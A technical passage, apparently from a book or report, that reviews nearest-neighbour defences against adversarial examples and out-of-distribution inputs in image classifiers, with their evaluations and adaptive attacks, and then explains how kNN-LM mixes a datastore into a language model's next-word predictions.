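The full output of a layer is too large to store for a billion images. The early layer that Dubey and colleagues tested produces 802,816 numbers per image, and the late one 100,352. They averaged the values over regions of the image, which left 12,544 numbers for the early layer and 2,048 for the late one, then used principal component analysis to reduce both to 256. The averaging also improved accuracy.

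The early layer had to be compressed much more than the late one, which may explain part of its lower accuracy. Compression does not block the attacker either, because averaging and principal component analysis are both linear, and an attacker who knows these operations can calculate gradients through them.

The choice of distance determines which stored examples count as close. Dubey and colleagues used Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For a query at (1, 0) and stored examples at (10, 0) and (0, 1), (0, 1) is closer by Euclidean distance, at about 1.4 units against 9, but (10, 0) is closer by cosine distance because it points in the same direction as the query.

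If the defender first scales every embedding to length 1, the choice no longer matters. For scaled vectors u and v,

½‖u − v‖² = 1 − cos(u, v),

so both distances rank the neighbours in the same order. The few-shot defect detector uses this form.

Cosine distance can be misleading when all the embeddings are far from the origin in the same direction. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they appear almost identical. If the average embedding is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Pulfer and colleagues subtract the average before comparing embeddings because they found that some foundation models produce off-centre embeddings like these. A defender can do the same with the average embedding of the stored examples.

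Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, complain that practitioners still choose the layer and the distance by hand. They propose to avoid both choices by fine-tuning the network for each query, so that adding a special patch to the query image makes the network assign it to a dummy class. The query's neighbours are the stored images that the same patch pushes most strongly towards that class. Having to train for every query would rule the method out for most live filters.

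### The number of neighbours and their weights

In Dubey and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with the number of neighbours and levelled off at about 50, both with 100 million stored images and with a billion. The trends were similar under two other attacks. The right number depends on how many examples each class has. With only 20 per class, at least 30 of 50 neighbours must come from the wrong classes, however good the encoder is. The defect detector, which may have only one reference image, uses one neighbour.

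Ghosh and colleagues point out that a list of neighbours can be fragile. If two stored images are almost equally far from the query, a tiny change to the query can swap their order. With k = 1, swapping the two nearest images changes the answer if their labels differ, while with k = 50 a swap changes at most one of the 50 votes.

A large k gives much less protection against a big shift in the embedding. The attacker moves the query, which changes its distances to all the stored examples together. If an altered image lands in the middle of another class, all 50 of its nearest neighbours may belong to that class.

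The votes need not count equally. A web database contains many images that belong to none of the classes, and the classifier tends to spread its probabilities widely over them. Dubey and colleagues tried two ways of giving such neighbours less weight. The entropy-based weight measures how far a neighbour's probabilities are from being equal:

w = |log C + s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + … + s_C log s_C|

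Here C is the number of classes and s₁ to s_C are the neighbour's probabilities. The diversity-based weight compares the highest probability with each of the next 20:

w = (p₁ − p₂)³ + (p₁ − p₃)³ + … + (p₁ − p₂₁)³

where p₁ is the highest probability, p₂ the second highest, and so on. The cube makes small leads count for very little. For 1,000 classes and natural logarithms, the two weights compare as follows.

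| Classifier's view of the neighbour | Entropy-based weight | Diversity-based weight |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of one class | 6.9 | 20 |
| Split evenly between two classes | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal probability for every class | 0 | 0 |

Both rules give no weight to a neighbour if the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes. If the probability is split evenly between two classes, the neighbour keeps 90 per cent of the full weight under the entropy rule, but only 12 per cent under the diversity rule.

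The diversity rule worked best with the billion-image database, where grey-box accuracy was 46.2 per cent, compared with 42.9 for the entropy rule and 41.5 for equal weights. With the ImageNet training set, all three accuracies were within 0.1 points of one another, probably because every image belongs to one of the classes and few irrelevant images need down-weighting. A team with a clean, labelled datastore may gain nothing from this kind of weighting.

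The weights depend on the classifier's confidence in the stored images, not in the input. An attacker who can alter only the input therefore can't raise a neighbour's weight, but can still change which neighbours the search returns.

### The size and content of the datastore

Each time Dubey and colleagues doubled the database, accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of points, with or without an attack. If each doubling added one point, growing the database from a million images to a billion, about ten doublings, would add ten points, and gaining another ten would take a trillion images.

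Dubey and colleagues also collected photographs with any of 1,500 hashtags that matched ImageNet's classes. Databases of these photographs did 1 to 4 points better than randomly chosen ones of the same size. That may be why a billion chosen images did better than 50 billion random ones, but the larger database also used more heavily compressed embeddings, which could explain some of the difference.

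A better encoder can improve ordinary accuracy more than a bigger datastore. Dubey and colleagues reached 47.1 per cent with the ImageNet training set and the ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues reported 83.5 per cent with the same stored images, but used human labels and the newer DINOv2 encoder. That is 15 points more than the billion-image database achieved. Both figures were measured without an attack, and DINOv2's collapse on the Oxford photographs shows that high ordinary accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

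Extra examples also did little on their own against an attacker with full knowledge. In the few-shot study, going from one reference image per product to eight raised the detector's score without an attack from 96.5 to 98.0, but under white-box attack the score stayed between 20.8 and 25.8. The extra images helped against the attack only after the defenders added two countermeasures, shifting the picture by a few pixels and passing its embeddings through a small correcting network. The score under attack was then 65.1 with one reference image and 82.6 with eight.

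### Keeping the datastore secret

Dubey and colleagues also designed two attacks on their own defence. Both begin by looking up the input's 50 nearest neighbours in a database that the attacker holds. One adds a term to ordinary PGD that takes into account the classifier's error on those neighbours. The other attacks the embedding and repeats the step

x ← x + ε · sign(gradient of the sum of ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²),

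where g computes the embedding, the sum runs over the neighbours x′, and ε is now the step size. Each step moves the input's embedding further from its original neighbours.

The defence gave little protection when the attacker held the same billion images as the defender. Dubey and colleagues then tested weaker attackers, first by giving each side 500 million images and varying how many the two databases shared. The defence worked while the overlap was small, but its accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew. In another test, the attacker held a random part of the defender's database, and the attack was stronger when that part was larger.

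Dubey and colleagues conclude that the defence can work in practice if the defender keeps the database secret. An outsider would struggle to assemble the same hundreds of millions of photographs, and the defender can randomise which images it includes. They accept that this is security by obfuscation and fails against an attacker with full access.

Keeping the datastore secret is weak protection. Many datastores are not secret, such as one built from ImageNet's public training set. A system that shows users the neighbours behind each decision also reveals its datastore a few entries at a time. A leaked datastore is much harder to replace than a stolen password, which takes seconds. Replacing 500 million images means collecting and embedding a new set.

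The more serious problem is that an attacker may not need the datastore. The two attacks of Dubey and colleagues use it because they start from the input's neighbours. The targeted attack of Lei and colleagues needs only the encoder and a picture of the desired class, and any sensible datastore will return neighbours of that class for such a picture. Dubey and colleagues did not try this kind of attack, so their results with small overlaps don't show that a secret datastore would stop it. A defender who relies on a secret datastore with a public encoder should test this attack first, because the test requires no assumptions about what the attacker knows of the datastore.

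## Turning neighbours into a label, a credibility score or a rejection

A plain vote among an input's nearest neighbours always produces a label, even when the neighbours disagree or lie far from the input. To reject an input, the defence also needs a score for how well the stored examples support the label, and a threshold below which it refuses the input or passes it to a person. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors computes the score by counting the neighbours' labels. Other methods measure distances, or train a second network to score the whole neighbourhood.

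### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors step by step

The method needs a trained network, the labelled training data and a calibration set, which is a smaller set of labelled examples not used in training. Papernot and McDaniel first run every training example through the network and store its embedding at each layer. For a new input x, they find the k training examples with the closest embeddings at each layer, by cosine similarity, and note their labels.

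They then take each possible label in turn and count the neighbours that contradict it. For a label j, this count is the nonconformity:

α(x, j) = (neighbours at layer 1 not labelled j) + … + (neighbours at layer l not labelled j)

With l layers the count runs from 0, when every neighbour has label j, to l × k, when none does.

A raw count is hard to interpret, because 20 contradicting neighbours may be normal for one network and alarming for another. The calibration set provides the comparison. The defender works out the count for each of its n examples, using the example's true label, and keeps the n results. The p-value of label j is the share of these calibration scores that are at least as high as the new input's count:

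p_j(x) = (number of calibration scores ≥ α(x, j)) / n

A p-value near 1 means that j has strong support, because nearly all the calibration examples had at least as many neighbours whose labels differed from their true label as the input has neighbours whose labels differ from j. A p-value near 0 means that hardly any calibration examples had as little support for their true label as the input has for j.

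The prediction is the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the credibility. The confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value, so it is high when no other label has much support.

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, the labels are A and B, and the ten calibration scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 13. A clean input has 3, 4 and 5 neighbours labelled A at the three layers. The count against A is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, and the count against B is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. Five calibration scores are 3 or more, and one is 12 or more. An attacker then alters the input so that it has 4, 2 and 0 neighbours labelled A at the three layers.

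| Input | Count against A | Count against B | p-value of A | p-value of B | Prediction | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Attacked | 9 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The attack changes the answer to B and lowers credibility from 0.5 to 0.3. Confidence hardly changes, because A has lost its support too. Papernot and McDaniel also found that confidence was high on most inputs, so they focused on credibility.

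The p-values are not probabilities that a label is right, and they need not add up to 1. They also don't improve the prediction, because a label with more neighbours across all layers never gets a lower p-value than one with fewer. Apart from ties, the label with the most neighbours therefore always wins. Calibration provides a scale for judging how weak the winning label's support is.

Adding up the counts across layers also discards information about where in the network the neighbours disagree. The attacked input's neighbours shift from A to B as it passes through the network, as the method's security argument predicts. But an input with two neighbours labelled A at every layer would have the same counts, 9 and 6, and the same credibility.

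To catch the attacked input, the defender must reject every input with a credibility of 0.3 or less, which would also reject two of the ten calibration examples, those with scores of 6 and 9. Credibility changes in steps of 0.1 with ten calibration examples and about 0.001 with 750.

### The original evaluation

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). They set k to 75 and took 750 calibration examples from the test data, or 850 for GTSRB. The early layers produced tens of thousands of numbers per image, so they used hashing to find the neighbours. Storing 20,000 four-byte numbers for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images would take 4.8 GB for one layer.

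The method was about as accurate as the network alone on ordinary images. It scored 99.1 per cent on MNIST against the network's 99.2, 90.9 on SVHN against 90.6, and 93.6 on GTSRB against 93.4.

Credibility also helped to find errors in the data. The method assigned some images, with high credibility, to a class other than their official one. Some of these images were plainly mislabelled, including a 4 labelled as a 9 in the MNIST test set. Others were ambiguous, such as house-number pictures showing parts of two digits.

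The digit networks received two kinds of unfamiliar input: images from another collection and digits rotated by 45 degrees. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

| Network | Unfamiliar input | Softmax probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 33 | 6 |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31 | 9 |
| SVHN | Animals and objects | 52 | 15 |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33 | 18 |

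The lower averages are encouraging, but they exaggerate credibility's advantage over softmax. Softmax scored almost all ordinary test images above 80 per cent, whereas their credibility scores are spread much more widely, especially on SVHN. An ordinary digit would therefore rarely get a softmax score as low as 33 per cent, but a credibility of 15 per cent may not be unusual. A fair comparison would set both thresholds to reject the same share of ordinary images and then count how many unfamiliar ones each score rejected.

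The evaluation also used three standard attacks, all aimed at the network rather than the neighbour search. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, in the direction that increases the error. The basic iterative method (BIM) does the same in many small steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest l2 change that alters the network's prediction. The l-infinity limit for FGSM and BIM was 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on GTSRB, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the percentage of attacked images classified correctly, first by the network alone and then with the neighbours.

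| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1 → 54.9 | 9.3 → 28.6 | 12.3 → 22.3 |
| BIM | 0.7 → 16.8 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 6.5 → 13.6 |
| CW | 0.7 → 94.4 | 4.7 → 80.5 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

The method recovered most of the labels under CW and few under BIM. CW stops as soon as the image is just across the network's decision boundary, so fewer of the image's neighbours have the wrong label. BIM keeps changing the image past that point, and Papernot and McDaniel suspect that the resulting images pick up real features of the wrong class.

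When the label was wrong, credibility was usually low, and most of the attacked traffic signs scored below 0.5. But a threshold of 0.5 could also reject up to half of ordinary inputs if their p-values are spread evenly.

Papernot and McDaniel then designed an adaptive attack, assuming an attacker who knows the training set. For each image x, the attacker picks a guide image g from another class, choosing the one with the closest embedding at the first layer. The attacker then looks for an altered image x* that minimises

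‖f₁(x*) − f₁(g)‖, with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε in the l-infinity norm,

where f₁ computes the first layer's embedding. If the first layer can no longer distinguish the altered image from the guide, the later layers can't either, because they see only what the first layer passes on.

The attack changed the predicted class of 19.6 per cent of the MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and 70.0 per cent of the SVHN images at ε = 0.1. Many of the successful images had also changed for a human viewer. In the paper's examples, the digit has become ambiguous or has turned into the digit that the method predicted. The paper argues that such an attack changes the picture's meaning, and that a limit on pixel changes is a poor definition of an adversarial example.

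That argument is reasonable for those pictures, but the attack was a weak test. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the defence. Yet BIM, with no knowledge of the defence, caused errors on 83 per cent of MNIST images with a smaller change and on 82 per cent of SVHN images with half the change. The adaptive attack tried to copy a single guide image at a single layer, when it only needed most of the neighbours to come from a wrong class. Later attacks aimed directly at the vote and the credibility score were much stronger.

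### What the conformal guarantee covers

The p-values come from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that turns any measure of strangeness into a score with a known error rate. The framework comes with a proof, but it is easy to overestimate how much protection that proof gives the defence.

The proof assumes that the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, as if someone had shuffled them all together and picked one out. Each of the n + 1 inputs is then equally likely to have the highest count for its true label, or the second highest, and so on. The chance that m or fewer calibration scores reach the new input's score is therefore at most

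(m + 1) / (n + 1).

With 750 calibration examples, a p-value below 5 per cent means that at most 37 of their scores are as high as the new input's. For an ordinary input's true label, the chance of this is at most 38/751, or about 5.1 per cent. Credibility is the highest p-value of any label, so it can't be lower than the true label's. A defender who rejects inputs with a credibility below 5 per cent will therefore reject at most about 5.1 per cent of ordinary inputs, averaged over possible calibration sets. This holds however bad the network's embeddings are.

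The guarantee limits false alarms but sets no minimum for the share of unfamiliar or hostile inputs that the defence catches. Letters and rotated digits received low credibility in experiments, but a different encoder might place the letters among the digits.

An attacker's input violates the assumption because it isn't drawn at random. Ordinary images that receive the wrong label with high credibility may be very rare, but an attacker can try thousands of small changes and submit the one that works. In the three-layer example, an altered image whose 15 neighbours all have the label B would have a count of 0 against B and 15 against A. Its credibility and confidence would both be 1.0, higher than the clean image's. More calibration examples wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimates for ordinary inputs more precise.

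The false-alarm limit can also stop holding without any attack. If a traffic-sign system gets a new camera, the old calibration scores come from a kind of picture it no longer receives. The defender then has to collect and label new calibration examples, but can keep the same network and datastore.

### Rejecting by distance

Credibility, like an unweighted vote, ignores distance. If all 75 neighbours at every layer have the same label, credibility is 1.0 even when those neighbours are very far from the input. A rule based on distance can reject such an input.

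*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* sets out the standard version. It takes the embedding from the layer just before the class scores and scales it to length 1. If z is the new input's scaled embedding and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored one, the score is

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖₂,

and the rule rejects the input if r_k exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold so that it accepts a chosen share of ordinary inputs, typically 95 per cent, and needs no examples of unfamiliar ones.

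The distance works as an estimate of how densely the ordinary data fill that part of the space. For n stored embeddings of m numbers each, the estimate is

density ≈ k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1)),

where c is a constant. A large distance means a low density. The formula also shows that k and n matter mainly through their ratio, which explains a useful result on ImageNet. Keeping a random 1 per cent of the datastore and cutting k from 1,000 to 10 left the ratio unchanged, and detection was about as good. The time per image fell from 10.3 milliseconds to 7.0, the same as for the network with no lookup.

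The paper proves that thresholding the distance is equivalent to making the best possible decision from the estimated densities. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions. An attacker would choose a dense region, so the proof does not apply to attacks.

When the embeddings weren't scaled, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. Ordinary images tended to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so the distances between ordinary images were also large and the unfamiliar ones didn't stand out.

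But scaling also removes information. The points (2, 2) and (100, 100) lie in the same direction from the origin, so they become the same point when scaled to length 1. The scaled rule can't tell the nearby picture from the distant one, and it will catch a strange input only if the input's embedding points in an unusual direction. This is less of a problem for real embeddings, which can differ in hundreds of dimensions instead of two. The lost length may not be very useful anyway. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of 17 detectors for networks that predict the properties of materials, a detector that used only the embedding's length did no better than guessing.

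The usual measure for these detectors is the share of unfamiliar inputs they accept when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* reports 29 per cent for the distance rule and 58 per cent for a threshold on the softmax probability. On ImageNet, the averages were 55 and 67 per cent, and the distance rule's results ranged from 11 per cent for close-up textures to 78 per cent for photographs of places. Training the encoder with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together, lowered the distance rule's averages to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 38 per cent on ImageNet, but a team with a frozen encoder can't do that.

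### Standing in later benchmarks

Independent comparisons usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing gives 50 per cent. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods and divided the unfamiliar images into "near" ones, which are hard to tell from ordinary images, and "far" ones, which are easier.

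| Ordinary images | Near, softmax | Near, distance | Far, softmax | Far, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 88.0 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3 | 81.6 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0 | 71.1 | 85.2 | 90.2 |

The distance rule always beat softmax on far images. On near images, it was the best post-hoc method for CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain softmax on both versions of ImageNet. This is probably because 1,000 classes fill much more of the embedding space, so an unknown animal usually lands close to a known one. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best in every test.

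*OODD* (2025) gives the corresponding error rates for the distance rule on the full ImageNet. At the 95 per cent threshold, 71 per cent of near images and 34 per cent of far ones were accepted. If 100 of the 10,000 images a service receives are unfamiliar, it would catch about 29 of them if they are near or 66 if they are far. It would also reject 495 ordinary images, so reviewers would see between 7 and 17 false alarms for every real catch.

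A rival method has moved ahead of the distance rule in some recent work. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input with the average embedding of each class, and measures the gap relative to how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. If μ is the class average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records the spread, the score is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

and the detector uses the smallest value over all classes. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input 2 units from the average scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 16 if it lies in the second. A neighbour search with plain Euclidean distance has no such correction for spread.

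Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, explain why the Mahalanobis method used to give erratic results. It assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread, but in many networks the lengths of the embeddings vary too much for this to hold. Inputs with short embeddings then look familiar whatever they show, and the method tends to miss even images of a single colour. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 first largely fixed the problem in tests on 44 ImageNet models, and the corrected method outperformed detectors based on cosine distance, including nearest-neighbour search. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also reports that a Mahalanobis method outperformed a baseline that used the k-th neighbour distance.

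The Mahalanobis method also needs much less storage. For ImageNet embeddings of 1,024 four-byte numbers, the class averages and the covariance matrix take about 8 MB, while the full datastore takes 5.2 GB. A team that wants only to flag unfamiliar inputs should therefore try the Mahalanobis method first. The datastore is useful if the team also wants to inspect the neighbours or correct individual entries.

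Results on photographs may not carry over to other fields. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc methods on medical images, and the distance rule came fifth on near images. For brain scans, its AUROC was 97.7 per cent on near images and 100 on far ones. For a classifier of surgical instruments in gallbladder operations, it scored 55.4 on near images and only 37.8 on far ones, which showed bowel polyps and eye surgery. A score below 50 means the detector usually rated the far images as more familiar than images of gallbladder operations.

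Part of the problem is that a classifier's embedding keeps only what helped it tell its own classes apart. Gutbrod and colleagues found that one set of unfamiliar robotic instruments clustered near the class "Grasper". Surgical smoke was also hard to detect, because it often lay away from the instruments and encoding it would have done little to help the network classify them. Setting the threshold wouldn't reveal such failures, because that step uses only ordinary images. Finding them requires a test set of realistic unfamiliar images.

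The best-performing method on the medical images measured the Mahalanobis distance at several layers, and Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the detection of changes in scanner and tissue stain to the early layers. This supports searching every layer, as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does. But the Mahalanobis method needs examples of unfamiliar images to fit the weight given to each layer, and Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 49.7 per cent for it on unfamiliar images similar to ImageNet's.

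Adversarial examples are harder still for the distance rule. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors could distinguish attacked images from the originals. The attacks targeted only the image classifier. When PGD attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255, the distance rule's AUROC was 55.7 per cent, only slightly better than guessing. Softmax scored 4.1 per cent because the network was more confident about nearly all the attacked images than about ordinary ones.

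The Mahalanobis distance scored 99.95 per cent against PGD, but only 52.9 per cent against FGSM and 49.2 per cent against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. A defender who had tested it only against PGD would have badly overestimated it. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that current post-hoc detectors are not ready for real-world use as long as standard attacks still evade them.

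Adding distance to a vote therefore helps catch inputs unlike anything in the datastore, but it does little to detect deliberate attacks. If credibility and distance each reject 5 per cent of ordinary inputs, using both will reject between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on how often they reject the same ones.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The distance to the k-th neighbour ignores how the closer neighbours are spaced. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses that spacing to estimate how many directions the data spread out in around a point. If stored points lie along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours found. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in D dimensions it multiplies it by 2 to the power D. The usual estimate from the k nearest distances r₁ to r_k is

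LID = −1 / (average of ln(r_i / r_k) for i = 1 to k).

Suppose an input's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each distance by the largest and averaging the logarithms gives −0.59, so the LID is about 1.7. If another input's neighbours are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.08 and the LID is about 12.5. The distance rule gives both inputs the same score because each one's fourth neighbour is 4 units away. A vote can't separate them either if all eight neighbours have the same label. LID separates them because the second input's neighbours are all at almost the same distance, with a gap between them and the input.

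Such a gap might indicate an adversarial example, if the attack has pushed the input off the manifold into a region where the stored points surround it at a distance. Ma and colleagues built a detector on this idea. In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues describe the method as estimating the LID at every layer. It also requires a small classifier, trained on both ordinary and adversarial examples, to decide which patterns of scores are suspicious.

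The need for adversarial examples in training is a weakness. Abusnaina and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, the LID detector reached an AUROC of 98.1 per cent against PGD when trained on PGD, but 52.5 per cent when trained on CW. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the attack it was trained on rather than a property that adversarial examples share.

### The latent neighbourhood graph

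Abusnaina and colleagues train a neural network to assess the neighbourhood. Their datastore contains ordinary examples and an adversarial copy of each one. They keep the protected network frozen and use only the embedding from its last hidden layer.

For each input they collect the five nearest stored examples, then the five nearest to each of those, and keep a fixed number of them. These examples and the input become the nodes of a graph. The input is linked to every other node. For any two of the stored examples i and j, the strength of the link depends on the distance d between them:

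A_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−t · d + θ)),

where training sets the values of t and θ. With t = −2 and θ = −4, two examples 1 unit apart get a strength of 0.88, and two examples 3 units apart get 0.12. A cut-off then turns each strength into a link or no link. A graph attention network, which learns how much each node should take from the nodes linked to it, reads the embeddings and the links and classifies the input as ordinary or adversarial.

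Unlike a label vote, the graph records whether the neighbours are close to one another or scattered, and whether the input lies nearer to ordinary examples or to known adversarial ones. If an altered picture of a cat has only neighbours labelled "dog", a vote would label it "dog", but the graph might show that it lies among earlier altered pictures.

The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks, two of them variants of PGD. The LID and "same attack" columns are for detectors trained on the attack named in the row.

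| Attack | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | LID | Graph, trained on the same attack | Graph, trained on CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.5 | 73.6 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| PGD | 51.2 | 68.0 | 91.4 | 63.1 |
| AutoAttack | 52.1 | 56.3 | 84.0 | 58.5 |

The graph detector was clearly the best at recognising attacks it had trained on. It also detected FGSM well after training only on CW. It lost most of its advantage over guessing against PGD and AutoAttack when it had not trained on them. The drop was smaller on ImageNet, from 98.4 to 89.6 per cent against PGD. A real attacker may use a method that is not in the defender's training set, so the last column better indicates how the detector would perform in use.

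Deep k-Nearest Neighbors did poorly in this comparison, and against PGD and AutoAttack it was close to guessing. The comparison used a much deeper network than the original set-up and 200 neighbours instead of 75, and it measured detection instead of correct labels. Even so, the method's strong results against CW on digits did not extend to CIFAR-10, where its AUROC against CW was 61.5 per cent.

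Removing the adversarial copies from the datastore lowered the graph detector's AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 91.4 to 85.6 per cent. The learned links also helped against CW on ImageNet, where the AUROC was 86.1 per cent with them and 79.0 per cent with a plain nearest-neighbour graph. Against CW on CIFAR-10, the plain graph did about as well as the learned links.

Abusnaina and colleagues also report results of 84.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 86.5 per cent on ImageNet against what they call a white-box attack. The attacker knows how the defence works and has the training data and the datastore, but not the graph detector's weights, so the attack is grey-box by NIST's definition. It modifies CW to push the image's embedding away from the stored adversarial examples, which is meant to make the graph look ordinary. An attacker with the detector's weights could target its output directly,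 which would be a harder test.

The detector is slow, taking about 1.5 seconds per image, including the embedding and the search. It also takes more work to maintain than a simple vote. When a new attack appears, adding examples of it to the datastore may not be enough, and the defender may have to generate a full set of adversarial images and retrain the detector.

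## Mixing a datastore into a language model's predictions

A language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Khandelwal and colleagues' kNN-LM looks up similar passages in a datastore and raises the probabilities of the words that followed those passages. This can improve predictions greatly on some kinds of text, but the size of the adjustment limits how far it can protect a model from attack.

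### How the mixture works

The defender builds the datastore by running the frozen model over a body of text. At every position, they store the embedding of the words so far, called the key, and the word that comes next, called the value. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" yields several entries, including one whose key is the embedding of "The capital of France is" and whose value is "Paris".

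To predict a new word, the model embeds the text so far and finds the k closest keys. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight e^(−d), and neighbours with the same value pool their weights:

p_kNN(y) = (sum of e^(−d) over neighbours with value y) / (sum of e^(−d) over all k neighbours)

A word that no neighbour holds gets a probability of zero. The final prediction is a weighted average of the neighbours' probabilities and the model's own:

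p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

Suppose three neighbours lie at distances 1, 1 and 2, with the values Paris, Paris and Lyon. Their weights are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.135. The model alone gives Lyon a higher probability than Paris, and λ is 0.25.

| Next word | Neighbours | Model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.845 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Lyon | 0.155 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The mixture gives Paris the highest probability. The other half of the model's probability is on words that no neighbour holds, and mixing reduces the probability of each of those words by a quarter.

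Many later versions divide the distances by a temperature before computing the weights. A temperature of 10 would cut the neighbours' probability for Paris from 0.845 to 0.69, because the difference between distances of 1 and 2 would have much less effect on the weights.

Khandelwal and colleagues used squared l2 distances and 1,024 neighbours. The best keys came from the middle of the model's last layer, after it combines information from earlier words but before its final processing step. These keys gave a perplexity of 16.06 on validation text, compared with 17.07 for keys from the model's final output and 17.96 with no datastore.

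### Results on ordinary text

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16.

On the WikiText-103 test set, the datastore lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 with no extra training, even though it held only text that the model had already trained on. Adding a cache that retrieves words from earlier in the same document lowered perplexity further to 15.79, the paper's best result.

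A datastore can also substitute for training data. A model trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia scored 19.59, and the same design trained on about 3 billion scored 15.17. The first model scored 13.73 when it used the 3 billion words as a datastore without training on them.

Swapping the datastore adapts a model to a new kind of text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which fell to 20.47 with a datastore of books. A model trained on books reached 11.89, so the datastore closed a little over 60 per cent of the gap. The best λ was 0.65 for books and 0.25 for Wikipedia.

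A datastore of unsuitable text can make a model's predictions worse. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, on Wikipedia text. A datastore that included Wikipedia lowered its perplexity by 8 per cent, from 10.63 to 9.74, but one made from mathematics textbooks raised it to 11.33. The first datastore lowered perplexity by only 4 per cent for the newer Llama 3, perhaps because stronger models have less to gain.

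Machine translation uses the same rule. The key is an embedding of the source sentence together with the translation so far, and the value is the next word of the translation. Stap found that for languages with few translated texts, their own datastores were too small to help much. Using examples from a language with more data worked better, and combining several languages in one datastore worked better still.

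### Why it works

Surprisingly, a model can improve by looking up text it has already trained on, possibly because the datastore contains details the model has not retained. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this explanation by training a second model until it had memorised the training text completely. Mixing its predictions with the original model's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, while mixing in the datastore lowered it by 1.9. They concluded that memorising text in the weights damages a model's ability to recognise similar passages, and that a datastore can hold the details without doing this damage.

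Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) analysed kNN-LM more thoroughly in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* Adding a datastore lowered their model's perplexity from 21.75 to about 19.1. Much of the improvement came from where the keys are taken. An ordinary model predicts from the end of its last layer, while kNN-LM also uses the embedding from the middle of that layer, which gives it a second representation of the same text. Xu and colleagues replaced the datastore with a small extra output layer, trained on the middle embedding with the rest of the model frozen. Mixing this layer's output with the model's original output recovered about 55 per cent of the gain.

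Approximate search also helped, unexpectedly, giving a perplexity of 19.17 compared with 19.74 for exact search. Xu and colleagues suspect that small search errors stop the system from following its training text too closely. Part of the difference arose because the two kinds of search need different temperatures, but exact search remained slightly worse after they tuned the temperature for each. In some set-ups, choosing the right temperature reduced perplexity by as much as 3.7 per cent.

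They also ruled out several other explanations, including the use of a second distance measure and the general benefit of averaging two models. The part of the gain that the extra layer couldn't recover seems to need a large datastore. Perplexity fell almost linearly as they enlarged the datastore to the full 150 million entries.

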